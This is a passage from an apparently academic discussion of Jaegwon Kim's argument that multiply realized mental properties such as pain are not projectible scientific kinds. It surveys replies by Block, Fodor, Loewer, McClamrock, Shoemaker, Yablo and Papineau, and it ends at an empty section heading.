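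The step about coextensive properties is useful because the claim that pain and the disjunction are one property is open to doubt, and coextension is easier to defend. If they are one property, the step is unnecessary, because whatever is true of one is true of the other.

Kim's example was the generalization that sharp pains given at random intervals cause anxiety. He argued that even if psychologists had confirmed this thoroughly in humans, they should not expect it to hold for Martians on that basis. He relied on what he called the Physical Realization Thesis, which says that a mental state occurs in a system when, and only when, suitable physical conditions are present in it. The thesis also says that the lawful relations among mental states are due to causal relations among the underlying physical states. In Kim's view, then, random pains make humans anxious because of how the human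 brain is wired, and Martian brains are wired differently.

The inductive question arises only if H leaves anxiety out. On some versions of functionalism, H comes from a complete psychological theory. If that theory includes the generalization about anxiety, then anxiety is part of how we identify pain, as seeking drink is part of how we identify thirst. Kim noted that on such a view humans and Martians can share a mental state only if the whole theory is true of both.

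If pain is not projectible, there is no general science of pain. There may be separate theories of human pain and reptile pain, just as the only theory of jade is the theory of jadeite together with that of nephrite. The same would be true of every other mental property with heterogeneous realizers. Livi (2021), in *Fodor, Kim e l'autonomia delle scienze cognitive*, describes Kim's strategy as a reductio ad absurdum of the appeal to multiple realization. Block found this result implausible for computer science and economics, though he expected Kim to answer that computer science is a branch of mathematics and that economics combines mathematics with theories of particular structures.

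### "Some property" and a list of properties

Kim argues that the property of having P is simply P, so the property of having one of P₁, P₂ and P₃ is the property of being P₁ or P₂ or P₃. On his view, calling pain "second-order" does not make it any less disjunctive. In a footnote, he points to the close logical relationship between "or" and "some".

The relationship is close, but it depends on the list being complete. If Ann, Bob and Carys are the only people in a room, then "someone in the room speaks Welsh" and "Ann, Bob or Carys speaks Welsh" are either both true or both false. The sentences still differ in meaning, because if none of the three spoke Welsh but Dan, a Welsh speaker, had come in, only the first would have been true. In the same way, "has some property that meets H" and "is in the human, reptile or Martian state" are guaranteed to agree only if nothing else can meet H.

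According to Block, Fodor's reply to Kim, *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years* (1997), distinguishes closed disjunctions from open ones. Jade is closed, because only the substances that are jade in the actual world could be jade in any possible world. Glass altered to look and behave like jade would still not be jade. Pain is open, because a silicon creature could be in pain even if none ever has been, and its state would then be another realizer of pain. Fodor thought Kim's argument depended on ignoring this distinction.

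Block was not convinced that jade is closed. If geologists found an unknown stone with all the surface properties of jade, we might well count it as a third type. Glass may fail to qualify only because it isn't a stone, or because people have always classified it as something else. Even if jade is closed, the contrast with pain weakens Kim's argument less than Fodor hoped. Kim had already said in 1992 that an open-ended list would not affect the metaphysics. He could let the list include every state that the laws of nature allow to realize pain, whether or not any creature has ever been in it. Silicon states would therefore already be on the list. The list might be infinite, but Kim was willing to accept an infinite disjunction or to talk of a set of properties instead.

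Even a longer list of states may not give us a property identical to pain. Loewer (2009) pointed out in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* that some functional properties may have realizers in worlds whose physics is very different from ours. It seems that a world of purely classical mechanics could contain something that does what a heart does. If the same is true of pain, a creature in that world could be in pain without being in any state on our list. Pain and the disjunction would then be different properties, since pain could occur without the disjunction.

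Some philosophers also reject the assumption that pain is defined by its function. Block himself held that we can't find a functional definition of pain, as a conscious state, by analyzing the concept. Kim allowed that someone could coherently treat pain as a first-order property that is characterized by how it feels and happens to have neural correlates. He aimed his questions at functionalists, who can't answer them this way.

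None of these objections defeats the argument about pain, because the rest of it needs only nomic coextension. Under the laws of our world, everything in pain is in some state on the full list, and everything in such a state is in pain. The list may be too untidy for this to be a law, but Block explained that many statements hold in every case the laws of nature allow without being laws themselves. If it is a law that metals expand when heated, then by nomic necessity every heated metal either expands or is made of green cheese. No physicist would call the second statement a law, but no experiment could refute it while the first holds.

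### Whether an open list is harder to project

Block thought that openness helps Kim. An open disjunction is a very poor candidate for projection, and if pain is nomically coextensive with one, then pain is just as unprojectible. A psychologist can't sample the realizers of pain that nobody has thought of, whereas a geologist who knows that jade is jadeite or nephrite can at least sample both.

Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith used openness against the reductionist in 1991. They argued that open-ended disjunctions of physical states cannot appear in laws, because laws explain and statements with such disjunctions do not. In their example, Mary walks down the street because she wants an ice-cream cone and believes she can buy one there. A statement that anyone in physical state P₁ or P₂ or P₃, and so on, will move along a certain path does not explain why Mary takes that walk.

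Jaworski (2002), in *Multiple-Realizability, Explanation and the Disjunctive Move*, agreed about Mary but asked why the physical statement fails to satisfy us. It is disjunctive, it is open-ended, and it uses no psychological terms, and any of these features could be the reason. Jaworski traced the complaint about purely physical explanations back to Plato. In the *Phaedo*, Socrates objects to the idea that he is sitting in prison because of the arrangement of his bones and sinews. The explanation he objects to is a single physical description with no "or" in it. The example of Mary may therefore show that we dislike physical answers to questions about motives, however short they are.

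Many properties that nobody suspects of failing to support induction also have an open list of realizers. Chemists keep making new materials, so the list of substances that can be transparent, or magnetic, or heavier than water has no known end. We still expect the next substance that is heavier than water to sink in it, because being heavier than water guarantees sinking. Induction is risky when something can pass the test for membership and still differ in the respect we care about, and jade shows that this risk is just as great when the list is closed.

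### The same evidence under two descriptions

Fodor also rejected the step from coextension to projectibility. On the view Loewer attributes to him, a predicate is projectible if it refers to a natural kind and belongs to the vocabulary of the science that studies that kind. "Pain" belongs to psychology and refers to one of its kinds, whereas the long disjunction doesn't refer to a kind in any science. Evidence can therefore support a generalization stated in terms of "pain" without supporting the same generalization stated in terms of the disjunction, even though the two predicates apply to the same things.

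Evidence can depend on description in this way for someone who doesn't know that the descriptions are coextensive. According to the Wiedemann–Franz law, metals that conduct electricity well also conduct heat well. Suppose an electrician who has never heard of this law notices that the best electrical conductors, silver, copper and gold, are all rather soft. The electrician has some evidence that good electrical conductors are soft, but no evidence yet that good heat conductors are. Loewer notes more generally, in a footnote, that one can easily construct probabilities on which one statement necessitates another and yet some evidence confirms only one of the two.

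A physics lesson changes the electrician's position, because once two statements are known to be true in exactly the same cases, they must have the same probability, before and after any further evidence. The ace of hearts was different, because "it is the ace of hearts" entails "it is an ace" but not the other way round. A psychologist who is certain that pain and the disjunction always go together must therefore be equally confident that pain causes anxiety and that the disjunction does. Fodor could still say that the psychologist supports the first claim directly and infers the second from it. That may be how people reason, but the two claims still end up equally well supported.

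Block saw that Kim needs a notion of projectibility that doesn't vary with what people know, and called it objective projectibility. It depends on how strongly the evidence in fact supports a generalization. In this sense, evidence that supports expecting one property equally supports expecting any nomically coextensive property. Block assumed that some such notion is available and did not define it further. One could define it by what the evidence would support for a thinker who knew which properties are coextensive but not how the untested cases turn out. For such a thinker, the transfer of support follows from the rules of probability.

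Objective projectibility also fits the jeweler of 1850, who was reasonable to generalize about jade from jadeite, although the jadeite was weaker evidence than it seemed. A similar calculation is possible for pain. Suppose a psychologist has established that random pains make humans anxious and thinks it 90 percent likely that Martian pain works by the same mechanism as ours. If it does, random pains make Martians anxious too. If it doesn't, the psychologist has no idea whether they do, and assigns a probability of 0.5. The overall probability that the finding extends to Martians is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. It falls to 0.5 when the psychologist learns that the mechanism is different.

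As with jade, the result depends on the starting probabilities and not on the word "or". Another psychologist might think that almost anything that could play the role of pain would also cause anxiety, and so use 0.8 where the first used 0.5. This psychologist's confidence would fall only from 0.98 to 0.8. Both psychologists know about the same coextension, but they can't determine from it which number to use.

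Loewer gives two further reasons not to rely much on vocabulary. The first is that describing a Martian in psychological terms doesn't change what it would do. If "pain" and the disjunction apply to the same cases in every situation the laws allow, then "if this Martian were in pain, it would be anxious" and "if this Martian were in one of the states on the list, it would be anxious" are either both true or both false.

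The other reason concerns two scientists who respond to evidence in the same way but disagree about metaphysics. One believes that the special sciences have irreducible laws, and the other believes that all laws come from physics. Suppose the second is right. Loewer asked whether either scientist would then be unjustified in making predictions, given that they make the same ones and succeed equally often. It is hard to see why either would be. So even if pain is a basic kind in psychology, as Fodor believed, that is not what justifies predictions about it.

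The step from coextension to projectibility is therefore sound on the objective reading, but it works in both directions, so if pain is projectible, the disjunction must be too. Kim admitted that someone could argue this way, but he preferred to start with the disjunction and conclude that pain is unprojectible, because on the Physical Realization Thesis the physical facts come first. His preference is reasonable only if there is good reason to think the disjunction is unprojectible.

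### A mass of two grams

Kim's reason is that disjunctive properties, unlike conjunctive ones, do not guarantee similarity. A red square and a blue circle both have the property of being red or round, but they share neither colour nor shape. But a property that does not guarantee similarity may still have similar instances. In *Who's afraid of disjunctive properties?*, Antony (2003) defends disjunctive properties. If she is right, a functionalist can accept that pain is one and still maintain that it is a proper subject for science.

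Lenny Clapp pressed the point from the other side in *Disjunctive Properties* (2001). Clapp argued that almost every property is multiply realized, even a mass of two grams, so Kim's reasoning would condemn nearly all of them. (Clapp's own account of properties, which *The Subset View of Realization* groups with those of Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson, is a separate matter.)

Two grams of copper contain about 1.9 × 10²² copper atoms, while two grams of graphite contain about 1.0 × 10²³ carbon atoms, five times as many, in a different arrangement. Copper and carbon are different chemical kinds, as jadeite and nephrite are. "Has a mass of two grams" is coextensive with an enormous disjunction that begins "is made of so many copper atoms, or so many carbon atoms, or some of each". If being coextensive with a disjunction of different chemical kinds were enough to make a property unprojectible,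 nobody could learn about two-gram objects in general by studying copper ones.

We can learn a great deal about other materials by studying one. A force of one newton accelerates a two-gram copper pellet at 500 meters per second per second. An experimenter who had tested only copper and predicted the same acceleration for a two-gram graphite pellet would be right, and not by luck. But the experimenter couldn't predict melting points this way, because two grams of copper melt at 1,085°C and two grams of ice melt at 0°C.

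Kim could reply as he did about African emeralds. The pellets differ chemically, but they share a physical property, since the masses of each pellet's parts add up to two grams. This property belongs to a single kind in mechanics. On this view, mass is like the temperature of a gas, and it does not vary deeply by Endicott's definition.

The reply allows mass to support induction, but it also weakens the argument that pain doesn't. It concedes that chemically different things may have an underlying unity, and that physicists may need a more abstract description to find it. The realizers of pain could have a similar unity. Nobody has shown that they do, but the fact that one is made of neurons and another of something else isn't enough to rule it out.

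Kim's argument is also hard to confine to exotic cases. Block observes that different people's brains carry out the same task, such as reading, in different ways, and that patients who lose an ability through brain injury often recover it through different neural mechanisms. Kim conceded that the neural basis of pain might change within a single organism, and he was willing to divide species into narrower structural types where necessary. If every such difference blocked induction, psychologists could not generalize about reading from one group of adults to another, or from a patient before a stroke to the same patient afterward. Yet they do generalize among human adults, often successfully, without first checking that their brains are wired alike. Some differences in realization must therefore be compatible with induction, but we cannot tell from Kim's argument which ones.

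### Rigid bodies

Block reports a counterexample from physics that Hartry Field proposed. A rigid body is one whose parts stay at constant distances from each other. Field defined rigidity as being subject to constraining forces that keep the parts at these distances and do no net work in any motion the constraints permit. This is a second-order property, since it consists in being subject to some forces or other that meet this condition. It is also multiply realizable, since ice is a crystal and glass is an amorphous solid, and different forces hold them together. If Kim were right, there should be no laws involving such a property, but rigidity figures in the laws of mechanics, along with center of mass and moment of inertia.

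Block answered on Kim's behalf by distinguishing two kinds of rigidity. Ideal rigidity is purely geometrical and means that the distances between points do not change. Its definition doesn't mention forces, so it is not second-order. Real rigidity is the property Field defined. Its definition has to mention forces because real bodies stop being rigid under some conditions, for example inside a black hole. Block suggested that the general laws of mechanics are about ideal rigidity. Laws about real rigidity would have to include the conditions under which it breaks down, and those conditions differ from one substance to another.

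Block replied that glass and ice do not count as two realizers of ideal rigidity because they have the property but do not realize it. When one family of properties realizes another, the lower family explains how the upper one works, as the energies and impacts of molecules explain the relations between temperature and pressure. But to explain how the center of mass of a piece of glass is related to its moment of inertia, we apply the same mechanical properties to smaller pieces of glass, so there is no second family of properties.

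The reply depends on a demanding definition of realization. The forces between molecules that keep the parts of a piece of glass at constant distances differ from those that do so in ice, and on a looser definition this difference is enough for multiple realization. The inductions succeed on either definition. A solid ball of glass or steel, whatever its size, accelerates at about 3.5 meters per second per second when it rolls without slipping down a 30-degree slope. Someone who had tested only glass balls would have good reason to predict this acceleration for steel, but no reason to predict that a steel ball will shatter if it falls on a stone floor.

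Block's distinction explains the difference between these predictions. As long as the ball keeps its shape, its acceleration depends on that shape, on how its mass is distributed, and on laws of motion that apply to glass and steel alike. Shattering depends on the forces that hold the material together. The prediction is good when the effect depends on something the realizers share, such as an impurity that colors both kinds of jade. Kim can say that the shared property is then not really multiply realized, but he would have to say the same about pain if its realizers turned out to share whatever causes anxiety.

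### What the realizers of pain have in common

The weakest premise is therefore that the disjunction is not projectible. Kim needed the jade example to establish this, but the examples do not establish it for pain. It is also doubtful that pain is identical with the disjunction, but Kim's argument can do without that claim. Support does transfer between coextensive properties if we read projectibility objectively.

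Part of the trouble is that the premise treats projectibility as something a property either has or lacks, when a property can be projectible with respect to one thing and not another. A mass of two grams, for example, is projectible with respect to acceleration but not melting point. Kim's conclusion about anxiety would need the narrower claim that evidence about humans has no bearing on whether random pains make Martians anxious. For that, the realizers of pain would have to differ in whatever matters to anxiety. His opponents conceded only that the realizers do not form a kind in physics or neurology, which was all they needed for their case against reduction.

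The realizers do all meet H, but Block thought Kim would dismiss this similarity as superficial. Block compared pain with dormitivity, the property of having some other property that makes people sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam are chemically different drugs that both have it. Suppose a laboratory finds that many samples of sleep-inducing substances all cause cancer, then discovers that every sample was secobarbital. On Kim's view, the laboratory has no reason to expect the same of diazepam. That seems right, because nothing about causing sleep suggests a connection with cancer.

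Other predictions about the two drugs are better. Both strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells, by attaching to the same type of receptor, though at different places. Patients may have seizures if they suddenly stop taking secobarbital after long heavy use. This gives some reason to suspect that the same is true of diazepam, and it is. Diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, also makes people sleepy, but by blocking a different receptor, so the evidence about secobarbital is a poor guide to its withdrawal effects. For these predictions, whether the drugs act in the same way matters more than whether they are chemically similar.

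Block also repeats Fodor's joke about the advertising question of what makes Wheaties the breakfast of champions. One answer is that many champions eat it, which is true by definition. Another would be a fact about its nutrients that only a nutritionist could discover. For Kim, the question of what all pains have in common has only an answer of the first kind, that they all meet H. If he is right, we cannot infer anything about Martians from the human evidence about anxiety. But whether there is also an answer of the second kind depends on how creatures that feel pain work, and Kim could not settle that by pointing out that "pain" is coextensive with a disjunction.

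The failure of his premise also doesn't show that pain is projectible. For pellets and rolling balls, we can use a theory of motion to work out which differences between materials to ignore, but we have no comparable theory of pain. If one psychologist puts the probability that pain causes anxiety in differently built creatures at 0.8, and a colleague puts it at 0.5, the first still has to explain why anything that plays the role of pain would be likely to cause anxiety too.

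## Kim's argument from causal powers

Kim's second argument that pain is not a scientific kind concerns causal powers, which are the things an object or state can bring about. A hot stove, for example, has the power to boil water and burn a hand. Kim argued that if the states that realize pain have different causal powers in humans and Martians, science should not group them together. There would then be no single law about pain and anxiety that covers both humans and Martians.

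### Two principles about causal powers

The argument relies on two principles:

- **Causal Inheritance Principle:** when a system has a mental property because it has a certain physical realizer, that instance of the mental property has exactly the causal powers of the realizer.
- **Principle of Causal Individuation of Kinds:** things belong to the same scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers.

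The inheritance principle applies to instances, so the headache you have now has the powers of the brain state that realizes it now. Kim did not equate the powers of headaches in general with those of any one physical property, since multiple realization rules that out. He defended the principle by arguing that if a headache had powers beyond those of its realizer, they would "magically emerge", with no explanation at any lower level. Mental events would then interfere with physical ones in ways that physics could not account for, which Kim thought no serious physicalist would tolerate.

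The principle about kinds was already familiar. Kim traced it to Hempel, among others, and noted that Fodor had recently revived it in a debate about the content of thoughts. Together the principles give this argument:

1. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer.
2. The human, reptile and Martian states have different causal powers.
3. Things belong to one scientific kind insofar as their causal powers are similar.
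4. Therefore instances of pain with the same realizer belong to one kind, and instances with different realizers belong to different kinds.
5. Therefore pain is not a scientific kind, and there can be no unified psychology of all the creatures that feel pain.

Kim took the second premise from his opponents. They call the realizers heterogeneous, and he thought this must mean that the realizers differ in causal powers and fall under different causal laws.

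Kim also connected this argument with the one about jade. Causal powers involve laws, and laws are projectible regularities. If we cannot project generalizations about pain, then pain does not figure in laws, so it is neither a causal kind nor a scientific kind. He suggested that the jade example might thus support the principle about kinds, though he called the reasoning rough and did not try to make it precise.

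This chain starts from the claim that pain is unprojectible, so it can't also support that claim. To add anything, the second argument has to run in the other direction, from a difference in causal powers to the absence of a common law, and that inference depends on step 4.

### One way of sorting or every way

In McClamrock (1993), in *Emergence Unscathed*, the objection to Kim is that step 4 is ambiguous. It has two readings:

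- **Weak:** some causal kind groups physically identical instances of pain together and includes no physically different ones.
- **Strong:** every causal kind groups physically identical instances of pain together, and none groups physically different ones together.

The weak reading is true, because a complete description of what the human state can do picks out a kind that excludes the Martian state. But Kim needs the strong reading, because otherwise pain might be a different causal kind that includes both. Similarly, French and German books that are shelved separately when sorted by language can be shelved together when sorted by subject.

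The strong reading does not follow from Kim's principles. If a pain has exactly the powers of its realizer, then a full list of the realizer's powers is also a full list of the pain's. But members of a kind may share only some of their powers. The shared powers can be ones the realizers already have, described in more general terms, and need not be new powers that emerge at a higher level. McClamrock adds that Fodor accepted principles closely related to both of Kim's and plainly thought them compatible with multiple realization.

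Astronomers group orbiting bodies by mass, position and motion, and ignore what they are made of. Suppose an iron asteroid and an icy comet are both, on average, four times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Each takes about eight years to orbit the Sun. Only the comet can grow a tail when the Sun warms it, but this difference in their other causal powers doesn't prevent them from belonging to one kind in the study of orbits.

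McClamrock's other example is a variable in a computer program, such as the balance of a bank account. While the program runs, the computer may move the variable to a new place in memory, compress it or write it to a disk. The physical states that store it at different moments typically share no physical feature that distinguishes them from states that store other variables. They all store the balance because of their role in the whole program. A programmer who has checked that a withdrawal of $20 reduces the balance by $20 when the variable is in memory can expect the same when it is on the disk. The programmer can't expect the withdrawal to take the same time, because disks are slower.

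The same physical event can also have different functions. McClamrock describes a processor that performs the same operation twice, storing a number at an address, once to record the carry digit of a sum and once to add a letter to a line of text. This casts doubt on the other half of step 4, that instances with the same realizer must belong to one kind. Kim could reply that the realizer includes its setting, since he described realization as the presence of a suitable physical property in the right context. But then some of the relevant causal powers come from a state's place in a larger system, and states of very different materials can occupy the same place.

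McClamrock conceded Kim's example of jade, because there may well be no interesting causal kind that consists of jadeite and nephrite alone. But that doesn't discredit other multiply realized kinds, and Kim's paper says almost nothing about genetics, computer science or any other reasonably successful special science. The examples of orbits and variables refute the general claim that physically different things can't form a causal kind, but they don't establish that pain is such a kind. For that, we need to know which causal powers the realizers of pain share.

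### Realizers with some powers in common

As Pineda and Vicente explain, Sydney Shoemaker individuates properties by their causal powers and defines realization as the inclusion of one property's powers in another's. In *Thoughts on Sydney Shoemaker's Physical Realization*, Kim (2010) uses a simplified version, on which a property Q realizes a property P just in case P's causal powers are a subset of Q's. Philosophers call this the subset account.

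Suppose that human nerves are electrical and Martian nerves are hydraulic, and that the states that realize pain in the two species have these powers:

| Causal power | Human state | Martian state |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: makes the sufferer pull away from a source of injury | yes | yes |
| *b*: makes the sufferer want relief | yes | yes |
| *c*: changes the reading of an electrode in a human nerve | yes | no |
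| *d*: raises the fluid pressure in a Martian nerve | no | yes |

The human state has the powers {*a*, *b*, *c*} and the Martian state has {*a*, *b*, *d*}. If pain is the property whose powers are {*a*, *b*}, both states realize it, because {*a*, *b*} is a subset of each state's powers. Either state is sufficient for pain, but neither is necessary. Pain has no power that its realizer lacks, so no new causal powers magically emerge. Human and Martian pains also share *a* and *b*, so they have some of the similarity in causal powers that Kim's principle requires of members of a kind.

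Shoemaker's fuller 2007 definition also covers a property's causes, and for these the inclusion is reversed. Anything that can cause the human state can cause pain, but some causes of pain work only on Martians.

In Lenny Clapp's 2001 version, the disjunctive predicate "is in the human state or the Martian state" can express a genuine property if the two states share some causal powers. The property's own powers are the shared ones, here *a* and *b*. A functionalist who accepts this can agree with Kim that pain is disjunctive and still hold that it has causal powers of its own.

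The subset account conflicts with the 1992 inheritance principle, which implies that a human pain has *c* as well as *a* and *b*. Kim later relaxed the principle. Bliss and Fernández, in *Causal Inheritance and Second-Order Properties*, quote a 1998 version in which the powers of the instance are "identical with (or are a subset of)" those of the realizer. They think the difference in wording poses no problem for Kim's wider reductionist project, but it matters for the argument about kinds. If human and Martian pains may each have only *a* and *b*, differences in *c* and *d* no longer force us to put them in separate kinds.

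Kim thought that Shoemaker had assumed what needed proof. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a property with no causal powers would satisfy the simplified definition. Shoemaker has to add that pain has some powers, and Kim remarked that T. H. Huxley, who believed that mental events have no effects, would have denied this. Kim also argued that if all of pain's powers are physical, pain is a physical property, even if it is not identical with any of its realizers. Shoemaker would not welcome that conclusion, but it does no harm to induction, since generalizations about mass, which is a physical property, are among the most reliable we have.

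Another objection is that pain and its realizer would both cause the same movement, giving it more causes than it needs. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* examines whether the subset account leads to this overdetermination. According to *The Subset View of Realization*, it doesn't, because the pain's power to make you pull away is the same power as the realizer's, so we should count it only once.

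### Red targets and square pegs

If the realizer already has all of pain's powers, one might ask why we should cite pain as the cause. Stephen Yablo answers that causes should be proportional to their effects, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo held that the target's being red is a better candidate for the cause than its being scarlet, since Sophie would also have pecked at other shades of red. He also made the stronger claim that the red color caused the peck and the scarlet color did not.

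The stronger claim is hard to accept because people often cite overly specific causes without seeming to be wrong. Someone may say that a double espresso kept them awake when any strong coffee would have done so. Touborg (2022), in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events*, counts such cases among the main arguments against making proportionality a condition on causation, and develops a reply from an idea in Yablo's early work. These cases do not count against Yablo's weaker claim that the proportional cause is the better one to cite.

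On this view, a person pulls a hand off the stove because it hurts, and would have done so even if a slightly different neural state had realized the pain. Yablo compared the relation between a mental property and its realizer to that between red and scarlet. *Crimson brain, red mind* objects that the two relations differ, in part because specific shades of a color exclude one another. A surface can't be scarlet and crimson all over, but a creature with two kinds of nerve could perhaps be in two pain-realizing states at once.

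Putnam makes a similar point with an example that doesn't involve colors. A rigid cubical peg with 15/16-inch edges passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The diagonal of the peg's face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, so the corners don't fit inside the circle. The explanation involves only shape, size and rigidity, so it is the same for a peg of any rigid material.

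Kim might offer to replace "is a rigid cube of this size" with a disjunction of all the microscopic structures such a cube could have. Haug replies in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that the disjunction would be just as general but a worse explanation. Each disjunct would specify kinds of particles, types of bond and bond angles, none of which matters to whether the peg fits. Even a single disjunct would have this fault. A physical explanation of pain in a single species could therefore include irrelevant detail too, so Kim can't avoid the problem by reducing psychology one species at a time.

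Haug also points out that we can confirm the generalization about pegs without knowing their microscopic structure. He takes the fact that "is a 15/16-inch square peg" is projectible as strong evidence that it picks out an objective feature of the world. This is reasonable for pegs, because we know from geometry that a new material will make no difference, but whether the predicate for pain is projectible is the question at issue.

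Proportionality can't answer that question, because we have to know what other realizers would do before we can apply it. We can say that red is the proportional cause of Sophie's peck because we know how she was trained. An observer who had seen her peck only at scarlet targets would have to try her on crimson to tell whether the proportional cause was red or scarlet. Similarly, pain is a more proportional cause of anxiety than its human realizer only if other realizers of pain would also cause anxiety. A psychologist who has studied only humans doesn't know whether they would.

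### Effects outside the definition

The subset account has the same limitation. Suppose the human state also has a power not listed in the table above, *e*, the power to cause anxiety when pains come at random. The Martian state may have the powers {*a*, *b*, *d*} or {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*}, and in either case it realizes pain, because it has *a* and *b*. Shared powers therefore explain why human and Martian pains both make the sufferer pull away and want relief, but they don't explain why both should cause anxiety, or give any reason to expect it.

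Adding *e* to the definition of pain does not help, because we would then have to test Martians for anxiety before we could say they were in pain. If we follow Clapp and take pain's powers to be those its realizers share, we again need to know what the Martian state can do before we can tell whether *e* is included. Kim observed that it would take a huge program of empirical research to establish that pain's causal powers are a subset of those of a given neural state. He was discussing explanation, but any inference to Martians that relied on the subset account would require the same research first.

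A shared power may also be largely unrelated to the other properties of the things that have it. *The Subset View of Realization* gives the example of table salt and sugar, which both dissolve in water. Water molecules pull salt apart into charged ions, while sugar molecules separate from one another and stay whole. The paper calls salt and sugar together a "spurious kind" because they dissolve by different mechanisms and their similarity is a coincidence. Someone who had tested only salt water would be wrong to expect sugar water to conduct electricity well.

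The power to dissolve in water, which salt and sugar share, supports some predictions. Both substances lower water's freezing point, as does anything else that dissolves in it without entering the ice. In a dilute solution, the size of the effect depends mainly on how many dissolved particles there are, not on what they are. A chemist who had tested only salt could therefore use the theory of solutions to predict that sugar water will freeze below 0°C. Whether the shared power supports a prediction about another effect depends on how that effect is produced.

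Even a power that two things share can have different results. Shoemaker's example is the shape of a knife, which gives a wooden object the power to cut butter and a steel object the power to cut wood. He says the shape bestows conditional powers, meaning powers that have an effect only if the thing has certain other properties. If pain leads to anxiety only in creatures with a good memory for past injuries, a Martian with a poor memory for them could have the same conditional power as a human and never become anxious.

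Defenders of the subset account might require that the shared powers form a real property and not an arbitrary collection. A coffee cup has the power to leave a round mark in clay and to look ivory, but nobody thinks these two powers make up a single property. *The Subset View of Realization* suggests that scientists look for powers that tend to occur together, so that finding some of them is evidence of the others. For instance, something that looks spherical will probably also roll down a slope. This is a sensible account of what scientists want, but it makes projectibility part of the test for being a real property, so it can't also explain why the property is projectible.

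Kim's best answer to all these replies is at the end of his 1992 paper, where he distinguishes concepts from properties. He accepts that all pains meet the specification H, but a reductionist who treats human and Martian pain separately can accept this too. All samples of jade share the hardness, color and other observable features that lead us to call them jade. These features give us a concept of jade, but they don't make jade a kind. On Kim's view, *a* and *b* may likewise be only the criteria for using the word "pain".

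The answer works against anyone who infers that pain is a scientific kind just because its realizers share their defining powers. It does not show that the realizers share nothing else. If psychological regularities depend on physical mechanisms, as Kim held, any anxiety that random pains cause in Martians must be due to Martian physiology. This doesn't imply that random pains cause Martians no anxiety. Ions and sugar molecules are also different, yet both lower the freezing point of water.

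Kim considered the possibility that one psychological theory is true of humans, reptiles and Martians. He said that its regularities would then have a different physical explanation in each species. A physiologist could use these explanations to show why each species becomes anxious. But unless the explanations had something in common, the agreement between the species would be a coincidence, and someone who had studied only humans would have no good reason to predict it.

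## Selection, design and physical constraint

An octopus and a person both move away from whatever hurts them. If physically different states produce this behavior in the two species, the similarity needs an explanation. Papineau (1993) argued in *Philosophical Naturalism* that some form of selection explains the similarity, which would otherwise be an incredible coincidence. Block thought that selection explains only part of it, and that the laws of nature explain more by limiting how anything can be built.

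### Brussels sprouts and thermostats

Papineau imagined that everyone who eats nothing but reheated Brussels sprouts develops inflamed ankles and knees. Nutritionists investigate and find a different cause in each patient. One has caught a virus from the sprouts, another has gout from too much uric acid, another lacks a nutrient that protects the cartilage, and so on indefinitely. Papineau thought that two causes with the same result might be an amusing oddity, but that nobody would believe in an indefinite number of them without further explanation.

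He argued that functionalists ask us to believe something similar when they say that a mental state has many physically different realizers. In his example, John Major and Boris Yeltsin each see an ice cream and reach for it. The cause and effect are the same in both men, but the brain states in between supposedly have nothing physical in common. A heated gas presents no such puzzle, because mean kinetic energy is common to all the cases and explains the rise in pressure.

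Functional definitions usually mention causes as well as effects. Yeltsin's belief that there is an ice cream in front of him is a state that seeing an ice cream brings about and that leads to reaching for it. No definition guarantees that whatever state the sight brings about will lead to reaching, so a functionalist can't explain the agreement by saying that it is true by definition. That explanation would work if the definition mentioned only the effect, because then we wouldn't say that Yeltsin had the belief unless his state could make him reach. Fodor's claim that the laws of psychology have exceptions doesn't help either, because, as Papineau pointed out, even a tendency would be puzzling if the states had nothing in common.

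Papineau's solution starts from domestic water heaters. They all contain thermostats that turn off the heating when the water is hot enough, but the thermostats work in many physically different ways. Nobody finds this puzzling, because manufacturers install the thermostats to turn off the heating. Natural selection can have the same result without a designer. Vertebrates that breed in a fixed territory have many ways of frightening off intruders, and each spread because it worked. Papineau thought that learning also works by selection. A child's brain keeps whatever pathways lead to success, so different brain states can make two people reach for ice cream.

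Selection therefore supports predictions about new realizers. Someone who has examined ten kinds of thermostat can expect an eleventh to turn off the heating, even if its mechanism is unfamiliar, because a manufacturer would have rejected it otherwise. But if the first ten also clicked as they switched off, and no manufacturer cared about the click, the eleventh may well be silent. In the earlier probability model, selection connects the realizers for the selected effect but may leave them unconnected for everything else.

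The argument also implies that some mental states vary more than others in how they are physically realized. Papineau regarded pain as part of the inborn equipment for learning, so he expected it to have one physical realization within a species, though different ones across species. A belief about ice cream is learned, so it could have a different realization in each person. On this view, a physiologist can generalize from one group of people to another more safely about pain than about a particular belief.

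Papineau drew the stronger conclusion that the categories of sciences that don't study products of selection, such as chemistry and meteorology, must be reducible. He held that nothing else could explain why different realizers behave alike. He thought Gresham's law reduces to psychology, because people spend the money they trust less and keep the money they trust more. His general conclusion holds only if selection and a shared physical property are the only possible explanations. Materials with different microscopic structures can behave alike in some respects although nothing selected them, so there may be other explanations.

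### Why pain might distract us

If selection connects realizers only for the effects it favors, we need to know what those effects are. In Kim's example, pains that occur at random cause anxiety. Block thought it easier to argue that selection made pain distracting than that it made pain cause anxiety. An animal that attends to a pain is more likely to do something about its source.

Block then argued against his own suggestion. A person running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to think about escaping than about the ankle. People also shift their limbs when uncomfortable, apparently without paying attention, and those who can't feel pain develop medical problems because they don't shift theirs. If this automatic response works so well, a good design might deal with more pains the same way. Block took the general lesson from Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who warned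 that it is easy to invent a story about why evolution favored a trait. Many traits may be spandrels, by-products of other traits, named after the spaces left over when a builder puts a dome on a square base.

We therefore don't know which regularities in human mental life to expect in other evolved creatures. Selection by itself also produces rather superficial similarities. Pens differ greatly in materials and mechanisms, but they don't dissolve in ink, because nobody would buy one that did. Block saw no deep scientific laws about pens, only consequences like this one that follow from what pens are for.

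### The Disney Principle

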